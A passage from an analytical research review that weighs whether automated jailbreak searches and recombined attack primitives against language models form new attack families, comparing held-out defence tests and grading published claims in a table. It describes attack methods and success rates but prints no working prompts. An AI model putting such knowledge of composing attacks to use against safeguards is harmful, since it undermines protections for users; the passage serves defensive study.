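Ma and colleagues based their own count of mechanisms on this work, although they use it to argue that new combinations matter. The two groups may not disagree much about the facts, since both find familiar parts in recent attacks. They disagree about whether a new arrangement of those parts is a new attack. A dictionary can't settle that, because the soup play inside an inspector's letter needs only two old entries, "fiction" and "claim of authority", whether the two techniques work separately or only together. Dabas and colleagues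 also train their defence on diverse combinations of skills. Comparing it with a defence trained on the same skills one at a time would show whether combinations present a separate problem.

FAR.AI's test is more direct evidence. Across ten model-domain pairs, the success rates of the random and expert-made composites had a rank correlation of 0.93 and an ordinary correlation of 0.95. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert amplified weaknesses that random search had already exposed.

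The rank correlation of 0.93 comes from only ten points, so its 95% interval would run from about 0.7 to 0.98 even if the points were independent. They aren't, because five come from each model, and a general difference between two models can produce a high correlation by itself. If one model were weaker than the other in every domain, for both pools, the rank correlation would average about 0.76 even if the pools' rankings of the domains within each model were unrelated. The observed 0.93 suggests that those rankings also tended to match, but they could match without the pools sharing a technique.

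For example, a restaurant might check its chatbot's responses carefully for soup ingredients but hardly at all for bread ingredients. A play and an inspector's letter would then both do badly on soup and well on bread, so their success rates would match closely even if the chatbot fell for each one for a different reason. Averages can also hide exceptions. If one of the expert's 500 composites exploited a new weakness and worked every time, it would raise the pool's average by at most 0.2 percentage points.

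The design also ruled out discovering a new primitive, which would have been the most striking result, because both pools used the same 67 primitives. The experiment could have found primitives that work only together, but that would have required measuring each pair's interaction rather than comparing averages.

Timm and colleagues nevertheless advise developers to extend their safeguards to more combinations of common attacks. This advice is necessary only if safeguards against single primitives sometimes fail to stop composites. Some combinations could exploit a separate weakness. It could also be that each safeguard is slightly unreliable, and that using several techniques together gets a request past them. Strengthening the existing safeguards might fix the second problem but not the first.

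### What defences against earlier attacks can stop

If recombination had produced a new family, a defence trained on older attacks should fail against it. Three groups have tested defences on attacks missing from the training data, but they held out quite different things.

Rainbow Teaming reported the earliest test, which used Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from 2023. Samvelyan and colleagues collected 1,500 prompts in 15 archives and trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of them. On the 300 prompts from the other three archives, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. Scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge dropped by less than one percentage point, so the model kept its general abilities.

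The held-out prompts in this experiment were new but came from the same attack families, since the same search, with the same ten attack styles, produced all 15 archives. Samvelyan and colleagues also tried PAIR, a different search procedure, and its attack success rate fell from 14% to 0%. But PAIR may well produce the same techniques, and its success rate was already low.

A second round of Rainbow Teaming against the retrained model brought the attack success rate back up to 39%. The new prompts got past a defence trained on earlier prompts, which is usually a sign of a new family, but the search had classified them under the same ten styles. The retrained model may have learned to refuse particular wordings, and the search may have found others.

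Pu and colleagues tested their meta-operations defence on whole published methods that they had held out. On Qwen2.5 7B, the four unseen methods had an average ASR of 91.7% without a defence and 4.2% with this one. With the defence, none of the four exceeded 6.3% across three models and two collections of harmful requests. The defended model refused 8.2% of harmless requests, down from 15.1%, so it wasn't just refusing everything unusual.

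A published method is not necessarily a separate family, and one of the four, FlipAttack, resembles an operation already on the list. The drop also does not prove that the unseen methods rely on the listed operations. SafeDecoding, an older defence without such a list, reduced the average ASR of the same four methods to 9.8%. Since a general-purpose defence did nearly as well, the drop is weak evidence of which techniques the attacks have in common.

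Another experiment by Pu and colleagues comes closer to mapping families. They trained the defence on operations from two or three of five published methods and tested it on the rest. Training on ReNeLLM and CodeAttack protected especially well against the other methods, while training on PAIR and FlipAttack protected less well. They suggest that protection carries over when two methods resemble each other at a deeper level than wording. A larger experiment could train a defence on each method in turn, test it on all the others, and group methods when training on one protects against the others in the group. It could also test hybrids, and a hybrid that got past every defence trained on its parent methods would be a candidate for a new family.

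*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) instead split its data by date, using about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later, at a setting where it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests. A detector retrained every week on its own labels, with no new human labels, missed 0.3% over the whole period. That could work only because most later jailbreaks were similar enough to earlier ones for the previous week's detector to recognise them.

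This result supports the sceptics less than it seems to, because the data favour familiar attacks. Piet and colleagues drew about 3,000 of the jailbreaks from just 76 templates posted on one website, sampling each template according to its popularity or how fast its popularity was rising. An old template could therefore appear again months later with a different harmful request. The main test held out later prompts, many of which must have reused earlier templates.

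Piet and colleagues separately tested two automated attack types that were missing from the data, GCG (the gradient-based method) and AutoDAN. Of the prompts that drew harmful responses, the retrained detector caught only 14% for GCG and 10% for AutoDAN. A second system, which extracts the suspected jailbreak and tries it on other harmful requests, caught 79% and 51%. It tests what a prompt does to a model rather than how the prompt is written, so it can recognise an unfamiliar attack but can't tell which family the attack belongs to.

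The AutoDAN result may be the closest anyone has come to testing a defence against recombined attacks. Two methods share that name, and Piet and colleagues appear to have used the one that refines hand-written jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm. If so, prompts evolved from hand-written ones mostly got past a detector that catches hand-written prompts almost perfectly. This still isn't evidence of a new attack family, because the detector reads only the text and may have reacted to unusual wording. These figures don't show whether the detector would have caught the prompts AutoDAN started from, or whether training it on some AutoDAN prompts would have stopped the others.

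### How new are the published attacks?

The table grades the main claims on the five-step scale introduced earlier, which runs from a reworded seed to a new primitive. Each grade is a judgement based on current evidence, and further tests could raise or lower it.

| Claim | Grade for now | Test that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming discovers new strategies across categories | Known technique aimed at a new harm | Have people label the finished prompts without seeing the assigned styles, then run the unusual ones against a defence trained on all ten styles |
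| Alotaibi and Ahmed's crossover creates novel attacks | New arrangement of known primitives | Remove each inherited technique in turn and retest on fresh goals |
| STAR's syntactic decomposition is genuinely new | Probably a known technique, since an operation with that name was already public | Compare the two definitions, then try to rebuild STAR's version from a dated inventory |
| RedDarwin's integrated two-parent skill does more than its parts | New arrangement, possibly one whose parts work only together | Run each mechanism alone and both together, then test a defence trained on the parents |
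| RedDarwin's discoveries go beyond the original methods | New arrangement, with a new primitive possible | Prompt the agent's model for techniques without showing it any skills, and attempt a rebuild from a dated inventory |
| EvoSynth invents new attack mechanisms | New arrangement, with a new primitive possible | Repeat the search with a model trained before a known technique became public, and check whether it finds that technique |
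| EvoJail finds structurally novel disguises | New primitive at most, probably in an old family | Test a defence that recovers the disguised request before checking it |
| FAR.AI's expert found no new weaknesses | New arrangement, which fits the claim | Measure interactions between primitives, and compare individual composites across many more models |

The two grades of "new primitive possible" are generous. They are based on the freedom that code gives a search, not on a specific technique that experts looked for in earlier work and could not find.

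RedDarwin's combinations are probably the best place to look for a new family, because they raised the average success rate by almost 35 points on the development target that most resisted their parents. Researchers could start with the combinations that gained most on that target, check that they still beat their parents when the parents get equal development, and then run them against a defence trained on those parents. A combination that got past that defence would be a much stronger candidate than any attack in the table.
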